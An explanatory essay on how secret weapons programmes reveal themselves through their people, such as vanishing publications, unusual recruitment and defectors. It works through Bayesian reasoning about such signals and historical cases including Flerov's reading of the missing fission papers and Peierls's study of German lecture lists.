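# Personnel signals of secret weapons projects: missing publications, recruitment and defectors

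## What people can reveal about a secret project

A covert project is a weapons programme whose existence or purpose a state hides from other states or inspectors. Governments have searched for such projects since the Second World War, using satellites, intercepted messages, environmental samples and visits to suspect sites. They have also watched people. Scientists who join a secret programme often stop publishing or move to a new address, and now and then one of them talks. A personnel signal is evidence from what a project's people do, stop doing or say.

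Information about people is most useful when a project's buildings reveal little. Satellites can detect the heat from a reactor that makes plutonium for bombs. A plant full of gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, is much easier to hide. One that could supply about ten bombs a year needs no more space and power than many large commercial buildings, according to the US National Academies' 2005 study *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. It is harder to keep the workforce small. South Africa's secret programme, which built six bombs, reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its life and at most 300 at any one time. The study estimates that even an experienced state would need several hundred people to run a fully hidden programme.

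### Why the specialists are scarce

Much of what a weapons designer knows is tacit knowledge, meaning skill learned by practice and contact with experts, which written instructions do not convey. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. The definitions come from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. A spy who copies a blueprint therefore does not acquire the judgement of the person who drew it.

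The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, at first underestimated the work of designing an atomic bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the design would be too easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had not taken seriously.

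*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Michael Aaron Dennis in the CIA's journal, gives further cases. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often could not build one until they hired someone who had worked with him. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. The designers were also trying out novel materials, so inexperience was only part of the trouble. Dennis adds that American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50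 people at that level.

Another case from Livermore is a counterexample. In the 1960s the laboratory picked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons, restricted them to unclassified sources and asked for a credible bomb design. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that they produced one. But theyworked only on paper and didn't have to do the metallurgy, explosives work or testing, where practical skill matters most. Dennis concludes only that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early, but seldom stops it.

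Rare skills also become less scarce over time. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only for technicians with unusual manual skill, but laboratories now buy a machine for it. A list of people worth watching therefore goes out of date as equipment replaces their skill. While the skill is still rare, though, outsiders can know many of the people who have it by name, because most of them trained and published openly before anyone sought them for a secret project.

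### Publication gaps, recruitment and testimony

A publication gap is a drop in open papers by certain people, or on a certain subject, where one would expect papers. In the best-known example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed during World War II that fission papers were missing from Western journals and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. At best, a gap shows that a project exists, roughly what field it is in, and who has stopped publishing, but not where the project is or how far it has progressed.

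Scientists who enter secret work straight from university also leave no gap for outsiders to notice, because they never build up a publication record. Danny Stillman, who ran the technical intelligence division at Los Alamos for 13 years, first toured China's weapons laboratories in 1990. He was surprised to find a very large programme staffed by excellent scientists who were "publishing nothing". American Scientist (2009), reviewing the book Stillman wrote with Thomas Reed, reports that the two had found the same thing in the Soviet Union.

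Analysts therefore also study the papers that do appear. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (2014) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses papers and patents to learn what technology a state has available. In *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024) try to infer intent. According to a summary by ESARDA (2024), the European safeguards research association, their method treats a researcher's papers as an incomplete series of actions and infers the goal that would best explain them. Such methods can detect a programme in its early years, but they have less evidence once its scientists stop publishing.

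A recruitment signal is unusual hiring, relocation or travel of people with a rare skill. Dennis, citing a 2011 IAEA report, gives the example of Iran, which appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach people how to make electronics for fast-acting detonators. At best, recruitment shows who is involved and where they work. The skill can also hint at the purpose, since a civil power station has no use for such detonators. The signal is weaker when a state trains its own people, and Physics Today asks where new nuclear states find their workforce if they do not hire unemployed Soviet designers.

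The third kind is testimony, which can come from defectors, whistleblowers or returnees. A defector leaves a state or its service and gives another state inside knowledge, as the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik did when he left the Soviet Union for Britain in 1989. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing to an authority, an inspector or the public, with or without leaving. The usual example is the technician Mordechai Vanunu, who described Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons work to the press in 1986. A returnee is a specialist who worked on a foreign project abroad, came home and can answer questions about it. Only testimony can routinely show what a project does and how far it has got. But a witness knows only the part of the project that the job required, as it stood on their last day at work, and may have reasons to embellish.

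The National Academies point out that a single leak among hundreds of staff could expose a programme. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of talking over the programme's life, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be only 26%. States try to reduce this chance by screening staff and telling each worker as little as possible. Disarmament advocates want to increase it with laws that require people to report forbidden work and protect those who do, an arrangement known as societal verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure reporting channels for secret AI projects. A hidden store of finished bombs needs few attendants, so far fewer people could report it than could report a production plant.

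### Leads and confirmations

Almost all personnel signals, including some very detailed ones, are leads. They tell analysts where to look, but settling the matter takes independent confirmation. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group with an obvious interest in embarrassing the government revealed a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. This lead was confirmed in 2003, when Iran opened its declared sites to the IAEA, including a centrifuge plant under construction near Natanz. Governments that skip confirmation may rely on false leads. The American case for war in Iraq included an account of mobile germ laboratories that an Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball had invented.

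Jack Zlotnick observed in *A Theorem for Prediction*, an article for the CIA's journal, that evidence seldom settles the case for one hypothesis and usually just makes it more or less probable. Analysts therefore have to judge how much a given sign should change that probability.

### How far a silence should move an analyst

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a certain country has a covert project at 5%. That starting figure, the prior, should reflect the base rate, which is how often a sign, or a secret project, occurs in the ordinary run of things. Then the country's specialists in the relevant field go quiet in the journals. The analyst judges that such a silence has a probability of 0.8 if there is a project and 0.1 if there is none. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a sign is if a secret project exists than if none does:

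0.8 / 0.1 = 8

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8 / (8 + 19), or about 30%.

Among 1,000 such situations, 50 involve a project, and 40 of those produce a silence. The other 950 involve no project, but 95 of them produce a silence anyway. Only 40 of the 135 silences therefore involve a project, and about seven in ten are false alarms, even though a silence is eight times more likely when a project exists. A 30% chance of a hidden weapons programme easily justifies a search, but not a conclusion, still less an accusation.

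The result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior is 1% instead of 5%, the same silence raises it to only about 7%. Continued publishing is also evidence, and lowers a 5% prior to about 1%. Starting from 5%, a second sign as strong as the silence would bring the chance to about 77% if the two were independent, and reaching 95% would take a combined likelihood ratio of 361. Often the signs are not independent. If a war has both stopped scientists from publishing and relocated them, treating the silence and the relocation as separate evidence counts the effect of the war twice.

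In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick traces the profession's interest in Bayesian methods to analysts usually having to judge on incomplete evidence, and so hedging with phrases like "very likely". An analyst who uses numbers has to say how often a sign of a secret project turns up for innocent reasons, though the numbers don't improve the evidence itself.

### Ordinary reasons for silence and departure

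Scientists stop publishing for many innocent reasons. War takes them into the army or into unrelated military research, and censors hold back papers that have nothing to do with the weapon in question. If war raises the chance of an innocent silence from 0.1 to 0.5, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1.6, and a 5% suspicion rises to only about 8%. Scientists also change fields, become administrators, fall ill or die. Companies withhold results to protect a patent or a product. Sometimes the papers were published, but the reader's library has stopped receiving the journal.

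Arrest and political disgrace are harder to tell apart from secret work, because the state conceals those too. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering deleted three defence scientists from its member list, according to Caixin's *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China’s Elite Engineering Academy* (2026). Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) gives their fields as radar, nuclear engineering and missile guidance. Two days later the Chinese Academy of Sciences' website dropped its profile of the J-20 fighter's chief designer, who had reportedly not appeared in public for over a year. By August two successive heads of the military's science and technology commission had also lost their academic titles, again without an announcement, according to Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026).

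A purge is a more likely explanation for the missing names than a new weapons project, though an analyst with only the membership lists might suspect the latter. In February the national legislature had expelled three senior figures from the defence and nuclear sectors, including a former head of the nuclear weapons research academy, and Caixin's *China Ousts Three Senior Defense Industry Figures From Legislature* (2026) linked the expulsions to a widening anti-corruption campaign. Deleting the names was also a poor way to hide a project, because they belonged to some of the most prominent people in Chinese defence research and their removal drew attention.

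The United States had its own scare in spring 2026, when a list of "missing scientists" circulated online and prompted inquiries by the FBI and a congressional committee. Tuquero (2026), in *Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists*, traced 14 names. One was an administrative assistant, another was a construction foreman, and a third worked for the drug company Novartis. Police had identified a suspect in two of the killings. heise online's *Eleven dead researchers, a supposed pattern* gave the base rate for an eleven-name version of the list. At an ordinary death rate of 0.4% a year, about 600 of some 50,000 people in security-related research should be expected to die in three years. Flam (2026), in *Math and statistics help explain the FBI's 'missing scientists' cases*, likewise argued that such clusters can be explained without a plot.

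The comparison with 600 is a little too reassuring, because six of Tuquero's 14 people had disappeared, and disappearances are much rarer than deaths. The stronger point in heise online's article is that whoever compiled the list looked through hundreds of cases after the fact and kept the strange ones. Analysts can make the same mistake with publication records. If an analyst follows 200 specialists in a country with no secret project, and each has a one-in-ten chance of stopping publishing for private reasons, about 20 will stop, and the analyst could write a worrying report about any five of them.

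### Why the historical record misleads

The historical record is a biased sample for estimating the chance of detecting a secret project, because it leaves out projects that nobody found. The National Academies reviewed American intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes, from the Soviet Union to Libya, and found that in every known case the United States learned of the effort fairly early and well before the first device. Because of the missing cases, that finding is weak evidence of the chance of catching the next project. Even in the known cases, early warning could be incomplete. India's 1974 test came as a surprise, although the United States had suspected the programme for years, and inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 war found a larger nuclear effort than outsiders had believed. Historians know much of what they do about the staff of South Africa's programme because the government confessed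 in 1993 and gave the IAEA a list of the people involved.

Intelligence services also keep some of their successes secret, because publishing them could expose a source who is still in place or a method that still works. False alarms leave even less of a record. An analyst who finds that a chemist stopped publishing because of a hospital stay has nothing worth putting in a memoir. The mistakes that do get into books are the enormous ones, such as the American belief, which Dennis calls false, that the Manhattan Project was racing a German equivalent.

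For these reasons, the worked example's figure of 0.1 for the chance of an innocent silence can only be a judgement. If the true figure is 0.3, the same silence raises the estimated probability of a secret project from 5% to only about 12%.

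## Soviet physicists and the missing fission papers, 1939 to 1943

A small group of physicists in New York, several of them refugees from fascism, began the silence that Georgy Flerov later noticed in Western journals. Their first attempt to withhold papers failed. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process physicists soon named fission. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction that might power a reactor or a bomb.

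The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew which element could sustain one. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed what Szilard did next from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. When news of fission reached him in New York in January 1939, Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!"

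### The failed pact of 1939

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he correctly believed was working on fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, but he did not yet ask Joliot to do anything, saying only that a cable might follow if the New York physicists agreed on some restriction. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission, without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in Nature that fission releases neutrons.

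The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but gave way to the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers.

Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and close friend of Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban, signed the request that went to France on 31 March. It proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had discovered what but delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep the important results from military experts. A rival group in Washington and the editor of the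 Physical Review also joined, so the French were the main group yet to agree.

Joliot's team had several reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in open science. As far as the French knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and the team doubted that everyone would follow it. If somebody else published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than any bomb. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news agency had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced finding the same neutrons. Szilard cabled to explain the mistake, but Joliot answered, "my opinion is to publish now".

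Columbia then released its papers too. On 22 April Nature printed the French estimate that each fission gives off three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and in Germany three scientists alerted the authorities in two separate letters. Weart thinks the note may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences about uranium.

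### Breit's committee

Szilard had failed to stop physicists from publishing on fission, but from September 1939 the war led scientists in France, Germany and Britain to hold back fission papers, along with anything else remotely military. Physicists in the neutral United States kept publishing. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactor design in February 1940, and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof.

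Szilard then suggested withholding a measurement that Anderson and Fermi had made of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and they had found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper at the suggestion, but George Pegram, who oversaw the group, asked him to keep the result secret. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper with a more alarming prediction, that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, should turn inside a reactor into a new element that would itself undergo fission. Without realising it, Turner had described how to make plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper.

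On 15 June 1940 the Physical Review published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reporting that they had made neptunium, the element uranium turns into before it becomes plutonium. They had not connected their work with the fission problem, but other physicists had, and protests arrived from as far away as Britain.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a way to censor fission papers without the government. The official uranium committee had done almost nothing about secrecy; at its April meeting, an admiral had only suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Breit had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, where he argued for censorship and became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium papers. He wrote to the editors of scientific journals and asked them to send him any fission papers before printing them. His colleagues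 reviewed the papers by post, approved the harmless ones for publication and sent the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit also told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks, his committee controlled what American journals printed about fission.

Until then, the journals had published a great deal on the subject. *Nuclear Fission* (1940), a review published that April, presented fission as the most important physics discovery of 1939. Turner (1940) had surveyed the field in Reviews of Modern Physics in January, and JF Ptak Science Books' *Turner's Bibliographic Review of Nuclear Fission 1934-1940* (2013) counts 133 references in it. Turner's survey goes back to 1934, so the number of papers from the first year of fission itself must be smaller. Accounts of what followed are less exact. Dyakov and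 Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history from the Leningrad institute where Flerov worked, date the disappearance of open uranium papers to the middle of 1940. A Soviet chemist who had followed the literature wrote in 1942 that such papers had almost stopped, which is probably right, since Breit's committee let some through.

### What Flerov noticed

Flerov was 27 in 1940 and worked under Igor Kurchatov, later the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project. He and Konstantin Petrzhak were measuring neutrons from uranium when their detector kept registering fission after they removed the neutron source. They had discovered that uranium sometimes splits by itself, a process called spontaneous fission. The Physical Review published their report that summer, soon after the McMillan and Abelson letter.

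American physicists didn't respond. The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin, who worked with Kurchatov, later called this silence "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief that America was developing a bomb. Ptak found the remark in a book by Herbert York, so it is a secondhand recollection. Ptak supposes that the American authorities kept quiet to avoid revealing their own project. But no such project existed in the summer of 1940, and Breit's committee was already screening any paper an American might have written in reply. The lack of a reply to one paper is also weak evidence, because most papers never get one.

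After Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet nuclear research practically stopped. Flerov enlisted and trained as an engineer for bombers. Late that year he got leave to travel to Kazan, where his institute had moved, and gave a talk there on a uranium bomb. One listener remembered the talk as "very serious and well-grounded", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Abram Ioffe, the institute's director, was much more reserved. Flerov also wrote to Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb that worked like a gun.

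Flerov looked through the foreign journals early in 1942, while he was posted to Voronezh. He found no response to the spontaneous fission paper and nothing new on fission, and the best-known nuclear physicists had stopped publishing in the journals. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, writes that the discovery made Flerov even more determined. Flerov was therefore already campaigning for a bomb when he noticed the gap, which gave him a reason to interpret it as he did.

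In April he wrote to Stalin, proposing a meeting on nuclear research and warning that if the West built the bomb first, "the results will be so huge" that nobody would have time to work out who was to blame for dropping the work. He also wrote to Stalin's secretary and to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defence Committee, the small group that ran the Soviet war effort. Dyakov and Gurevich write that it is still unclear what happened to the original letters to the government, although the proposals in them are well known, partly from what he sent to Kurchatov and Ioffe. It is also unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him.

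### Other explanations for the gap

The missing names were stronger evidence than the missing papers. If American physicists had lost interest in fission or run into technical trouble, they would have moved on to other subjects, such as cosmic rays, and their names would still have appeared in the journals. A broken postal service couldn't explain the missing papers either, because the journals had arrived and only one subject was absent from them.

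War work was a better rival explanation, since it would explain why both the papers and the names had disappeared. Many American nuclear physicists did leave for radar research from late 1940, and a reader in Voronezh could not have told them apart from people working on a bomb. Flerov knew that war could have this effect, because it had happened at his own institute and he was himself in uniform when he read the journals. But the timing counted against this explanation. The American papers had thinned out from the middle of 1940, about eighteen months before the United States entered the war. The lack of British, French and German papers was much less informative, because scientists in those countries had stopped publishing on anything of military use.

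The gap began because a few physicists had censored themselves by private letter. Flerov probably didn't consider this explanation, and no account of his search suggests that he had heard of Breit's committee. He was right in early 1942 to conclude that the West had a secret bomb project, but a reader who drew that conclusion from the same journals in the autumn of 1940 would have been wrong about America. The silence then showed only that American physicists considered the subject dangerous. Roosevelt did not tell his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to go ahead and explore a bomb until October 1941.

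Soviet journals are a good test of Flerov's method because they stopped publishing fission papers too. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, the leading Soviet theorists of chain reactions, sent the second half of a long review to a physics journal in 1941, and it appeared in 1983. The Soviet Union had no bomb project in early 1942, and its fission researchers were working on explosives, armour and ships, or serving in the army. An American who noticed at the time that Soviet fission research and its best authors had vanished from the journals might well have wrongly inferred a bomb project.

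A review of fission by the same two theorists cited nearly all the notable nuclear physicists of the time but, as Dyakov and Gurevich point out, neither Kurchatov nor Robert Oppenheimer. Those two were soon running the scientific side of the Soviet and American projects, so an analyst who had taken a watch list from that review would have missed both.

### Letters, spies and Stalin's order

By April 1942, when Flerov wrote to Stalin, Moscow had possessed a British report on the bomb for about six months. That doesn't fit well with the popular story that Flerov's letter alerted Stalin to the bomb and so began the Soviet project. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* tells roughly that story, adding that the army released Flerov in 1943 after spies had confirmed his suspicion.

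The report came from the MAUD committee, a group of physicists whom the British government had asked whether a bomb was feasible. In July 1941 they concluded that it was, using about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, and that Britain could have one within a few years. A Soviet agent in London passed on their report, but nobody in Moscow acted on it when it arrived that October. Holloway gives two reasons in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). German armies were approaching the city, and a weapon three years away was not urgent. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also thought that the material from his British agents was suspiciously good and might be a trap.

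Scientists knew nothing of these reports. In May 1942 Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy of Sciences whether anyone could really use nuclear energy. Vitaly Khlopin, the chemist who headed the Academy's uranium commission, replied that a military use was very unlikely during the current war. But he added that Western publications had almost ceased over the past year, and that this alone gave grounds for thinking that others took the work seriously and were doing it in secret. *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a history based on the Academy's archive, prints parts of his reply.

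Khlopin had drawn the same inference as Flerov at about the same time and reported it to an intelligence service, but he gave the opposite advice. He concluded from the missing publications that other countries had secret research. He could not tell from them whether a bomb would work, so he relied on his own estimate. Flerov, who had sketched a bomb, was more optimistic. Khlopin had not read the MAUD report, which dealt with whether a bomb would work.

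Military intelligence sent its own material on uranium to Kaftanov in August. He already knew something of the subject from a visit to Hahn's laboratory in Berlin during the Nazi-Soviet pact. In a 1985 magazine article, he recalled that Flerov's letter and the intelligence material together led him to approach Ioffe. Kaftanov and Ioffe signed a short letter calling for a research centre on atomic weapons. *Атомная эра* treats this letter as the basis of the order that Stalin signed on 28 September 1942. Kaftanov's recollection is the best evidence that Flerov's letters influenced the decision, but he published it 43 years later, and it concerns Flerov's letter to him rather than the famous one to Stalin.

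Stalin's order was modest. It required the Academy to resume research on uranium, set up a special laboratory, and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Kurchatov went to Moscow in October 1942 and read the intelligence files, including the MAUD report. He then told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. In February 1943 the State Defence Committee put him in scientific charge of the work, and in March he became head of the new Laboratory No. 2. An order in August 1943 listed the laboratory's first eleven staff members, all from Ioffe's institute, including Flerov. A government commission had approved Flerov's recall from the army in June 1942, before Stalin's order, and he was back on the institute's staff that August.

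Peierls doubts that the letter to Stalin would have made a difference by itself. In his account, the MAUD report and intelligence about German research together made Stalin think seriously about the matter. Holloway also traces the decision through the British report, the news of German work and a detailed directive that Ioffe drafted. But he stresses that the Soviet Union had a strong community of physicists who could use what the spies delivered and could have proceeded without it, though more slowly.

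The documents that Russia has published need some care, because the organisations that released them were parties to the argument over credit and had little reason to play down their own part. In the early 1990s a Russian history journal printed a set from the foreign intelligence service about its own contribution. The scientists' and engineers' records were still secret at that point, according to a complaint in the introduction to Terletsky (2020), *Копенгагенская операция советской разведки*, a physicist's memoir of a later spying mission. *Атомная эра*, the Academy's history, credits Flerov and Ioffe as well as the spies.

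Espionage probably mattered more than the missing papers. It gave the government a reason to act and gave Kurchatov technical information that a gap in the journals could not have supplied. Flerov's letter to Kaftanov probably helped, because Kaftanov was about to receive secret evidence for the same conclusion. Beria feared that the British had planted the documents his spies obtained, but the two-year gap in American journals came from a separate source and would have been difficult to fake. The gap could therefore have supported the stolen report independently, although there is no evidence that Beria used it that way.

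Neither the spies nor the letters produced a crash programme. Holloway estimates that the project employed about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, in early 1945. Stalin made it the country's first priority only after Hiroshima, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, most in mining and construction.

### What publishing and stopping each gave away

Szilard and Joliot had disagreed about how much an open paper would help a rival, and the Soviet files offer some evidence. In February 1941 the Kharkov physicist Viktor Maslov urged the defence commissar to set up a uranium laboratory (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). He wrote that many studies, mainly foreign, had shown that a chain reaction was possible, and that uranium would probably make an explosive of unheard-of power. He and a colleague had submitted a bomb proposal the previous October.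 The design would not have worked, and reviewers rejected the whole idea, but Soviet physicists had got that far by reading Western journals, without help from spies.

Peierls published a paper on calculating the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, after wondering whether he should. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch used the method in the memorandum that convinced British officials to take the bomb seriously. Holloway reports that Zeldovich and Khariton used the same paper in 1941 to calculate a critical mass of 10 kilograms, and that the German invasion prevented them from publishing their work.

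Stopping publication gave away much less than continuing would have. A reader of the journals could infer that American physicists had something to hide, but not what they had found. The carbon measurement is the clearest case. German physicists did their own experiments later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, of which they never obtained enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is a large claim for one measurement, since the German project had other problems, but the figure would have removed a serious obstacle. Turner's withheld prediction is a second case. Szilard asked him to delay publishing it, and Kurchatov added plutonium to the Soviet programme only nearly three years later, in March 1943, after reading about it in intelligence reports.

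How much the silence revealed therefore depended on what else the rival knew. A government that already had the MAUD report learned little from the missing papers. Scientists whom that government had not told about the report, such as Khlopin, learned far more, and for a country without spies in London the missing papers would have been the main warning. Their absence was also conspicuous because it came late. By June 1940 physicists all over the world had been reading about fission for almost eighteen months and expected more papers. A company that publishes less about its AI research after years of openness makes a similar trade, since it protects its methods but draws attention to their existence.

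It is uncertain whether anyone in Germany or Japan read the gap as Flerov did. Weart, who describes in some detail how American secrecy affected German physicists, mentions no German who drew that conclusion, and he doesn't discuss Japan. British analysts were studying the German physicists' own papers and movements. A later episode suggests that Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German uranium project, had not made much of the gap. He was a prisoner at Farm Hall, an English country house that his captors had bugged, when the BBC announced the bombing of Hiroshima on the evening of 6 August 1945. According to Holloway, he was very sceptical at first and suggested that some dilettante had persuaded the Americans that they had an atomic bomb.

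## British analysts and the German physicists who stayed in place, 1940 to 1945

Rudolf Peierls, who was working on the British bomb in Birmingham, looked for German physicists whose names had disappeared, the same kind of evidence from which Flerov inferred a secret project. He found hardly any and correctly concluded that Germany had no large bomb project. American leaders were not reassured, and kept searching until they had obtained the German physicists' papers and then captured the physicists.

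### Peierls and the lecture lists

Peierls was born in Germany and had studied under Werner Heisenberg, so he knew who mattered in German physics. Early in the war British intelligence officers asked him, through an intermediary, how they could find out what Germany was doing about atomic energy. He replied that certain people would probably be involved, and that it would help to know whether they were away from their universities or had many visitors. Heisenberg was the first name on his list. The officers replied that this was a peculiar choice, since Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record of him leaving Britain.

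Peierls was horrified, and decided to see what he could learn from publications. He described his method to the historian Mark Walker in the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Rudolf Ernst Peierls, 1985 April 7*. Each semester the German journal Physikalische Zeitschrift listed the physics lectures at every university in the country. Peierls thought nobody could fake the list, because people at the universities would notice if a listed lecturer wasn't lecturing. Nearly all the physicists were in their normal places, teaching their normal subjects. A British or American list would have looked very different, and not only because of atomic work.

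Peierls then looked at the exceptions. Heisenberg was not lecturing, apart from a formal lecture in Vienna that contained nothing new. A student at Leipzig, Heisenberg's university, published what was obviously a thesis and thanked a different professor, although the subject would have interested Heisenberg. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg "was up to something". He also went through another journal's summaries of recent papers and noted who wrote the ones on nuclear physics and on isotope separation, the sorting of rare, fissile uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. That gave him more names, including Karl Wirtz, though he admitted he didn't get them all. His main impression, as the American Institute of Physics recorded it, was of "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

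Peierls told this story in 1985 and again in *The New York Review of Books* in 1993, both times after the answer was known. His memory was imperfect, and in the second account he dated the American investigation of the German project to 1947, about three years too late. But *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, describes similar checks by the British government's MAUD committee. Soon after its first meeting in April 1940, the committee began monitoring German work. It listed the scientists Germany would need, studied German journals obtained through neutral countries, and looked for university classes taught by the leading atomic physicists.

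Klaus Fuchs's role is harder to establish. Fuchs, another refugee from Germany, became Peierls's assistant in May 1941, according to *Bruno Touschek in Glasgow. The making of a theoretical physicist* (2020). Biographers credit him with helping to read the German literature, but Peierls mentions no helper when he describes the search. Fuchs arrived about a year after the MAUD committee started its monitoring, so he did not originate the method. He was soon passing information to the Soviet Union, which may therefore have learned what the physicists in Birmingham thought of the German project.

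### Rosbaud, free publication and radio traffic

R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, drew a similar conclusion from the German papers themselves. According to *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (Military History Now, 2018), a popular account, he reasoned that Germany must have looked into a bomb early in the war, found it impracticable, and then let its physicists publish to claim priority for their discoveries. This agreed with reports from Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian metallurgist who advised the German scientific publisher Springer and secretly worked for the British. Similar news came from Norway, through German physicists working there.

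Opponents of the Nazi regime sent other messages. Peierls recalls that a few warned of a bomb programme but that most described only a small reactor project. The physicist Fritz Houtermans, who did not belong to the project, sent a message to the United States with a refugee. He reported that many German physicists were working on a bomb and that Heisenberg was trying to delay it. Peierls points out that the first claim was misleading, and sees little reason to trust the second.

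Rosbaud, the travellers and the journals overlapped more than they seemed to, because all three drew on what German academic physicists knew. If the army had hidden a separate team from those physicists, all three sources could have agreed and been wrong.

Intercepted radio messages offered a more independent check. Charles Frank, who worked in British scientific intelligence, told an interviewer for the American Institute of Physics that he spoke to a contact at the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park about once a day. He heard almost nothing explicitly nuclear. Frank reasoned that a project close to building bombs might not have needed radio, but that if it did, it would probably have had its own code. The British could not read every German code, but they had a rough idea of what the unread ones were for. But the Germans might have banned any mention of a bomb by radio, so Frank's group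 could say only that, on the evidence available, there did not appear to be a project.

Peierls convinced himself early in the war that Germany had no large-scale atomic bomb project. British officials reached the same view more slowly, by about the start of 1944. Even then, British intelligence kept looking for any link between the scientists, the raw materials and the kind of industrial plant that a bomb would require.

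### Why the Americans remained unconvinced

American scientists had at first thought the danger much greater. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the plutonium research in Chicago, warned Vannevar Bush that Germany might be dropping fission bombs in 1943. Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner gave similar dates. Urey assumed that the Germans were as efficient as the Americans and had started a year earlier, so he based his estimate on American progress plus a year. That December Bush told the vice president and the heads of the War Department that "almost no real information is available", but he still thought that Germany might be six months or a year ahead.

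The little information that did arrive was often poor. Leo Szilard suggested that the Germans might already have a working chain reaction. He had heard this from a friend in Switzerland, who got it from a German physicist's son, who got it from his father. Other information was solid and alarming. Germany had captured Europe's largest stock of uranium oxide in Belgium and was trying to increase heavy water production in Norway, but both materials would also have been useful to a small reactor project.

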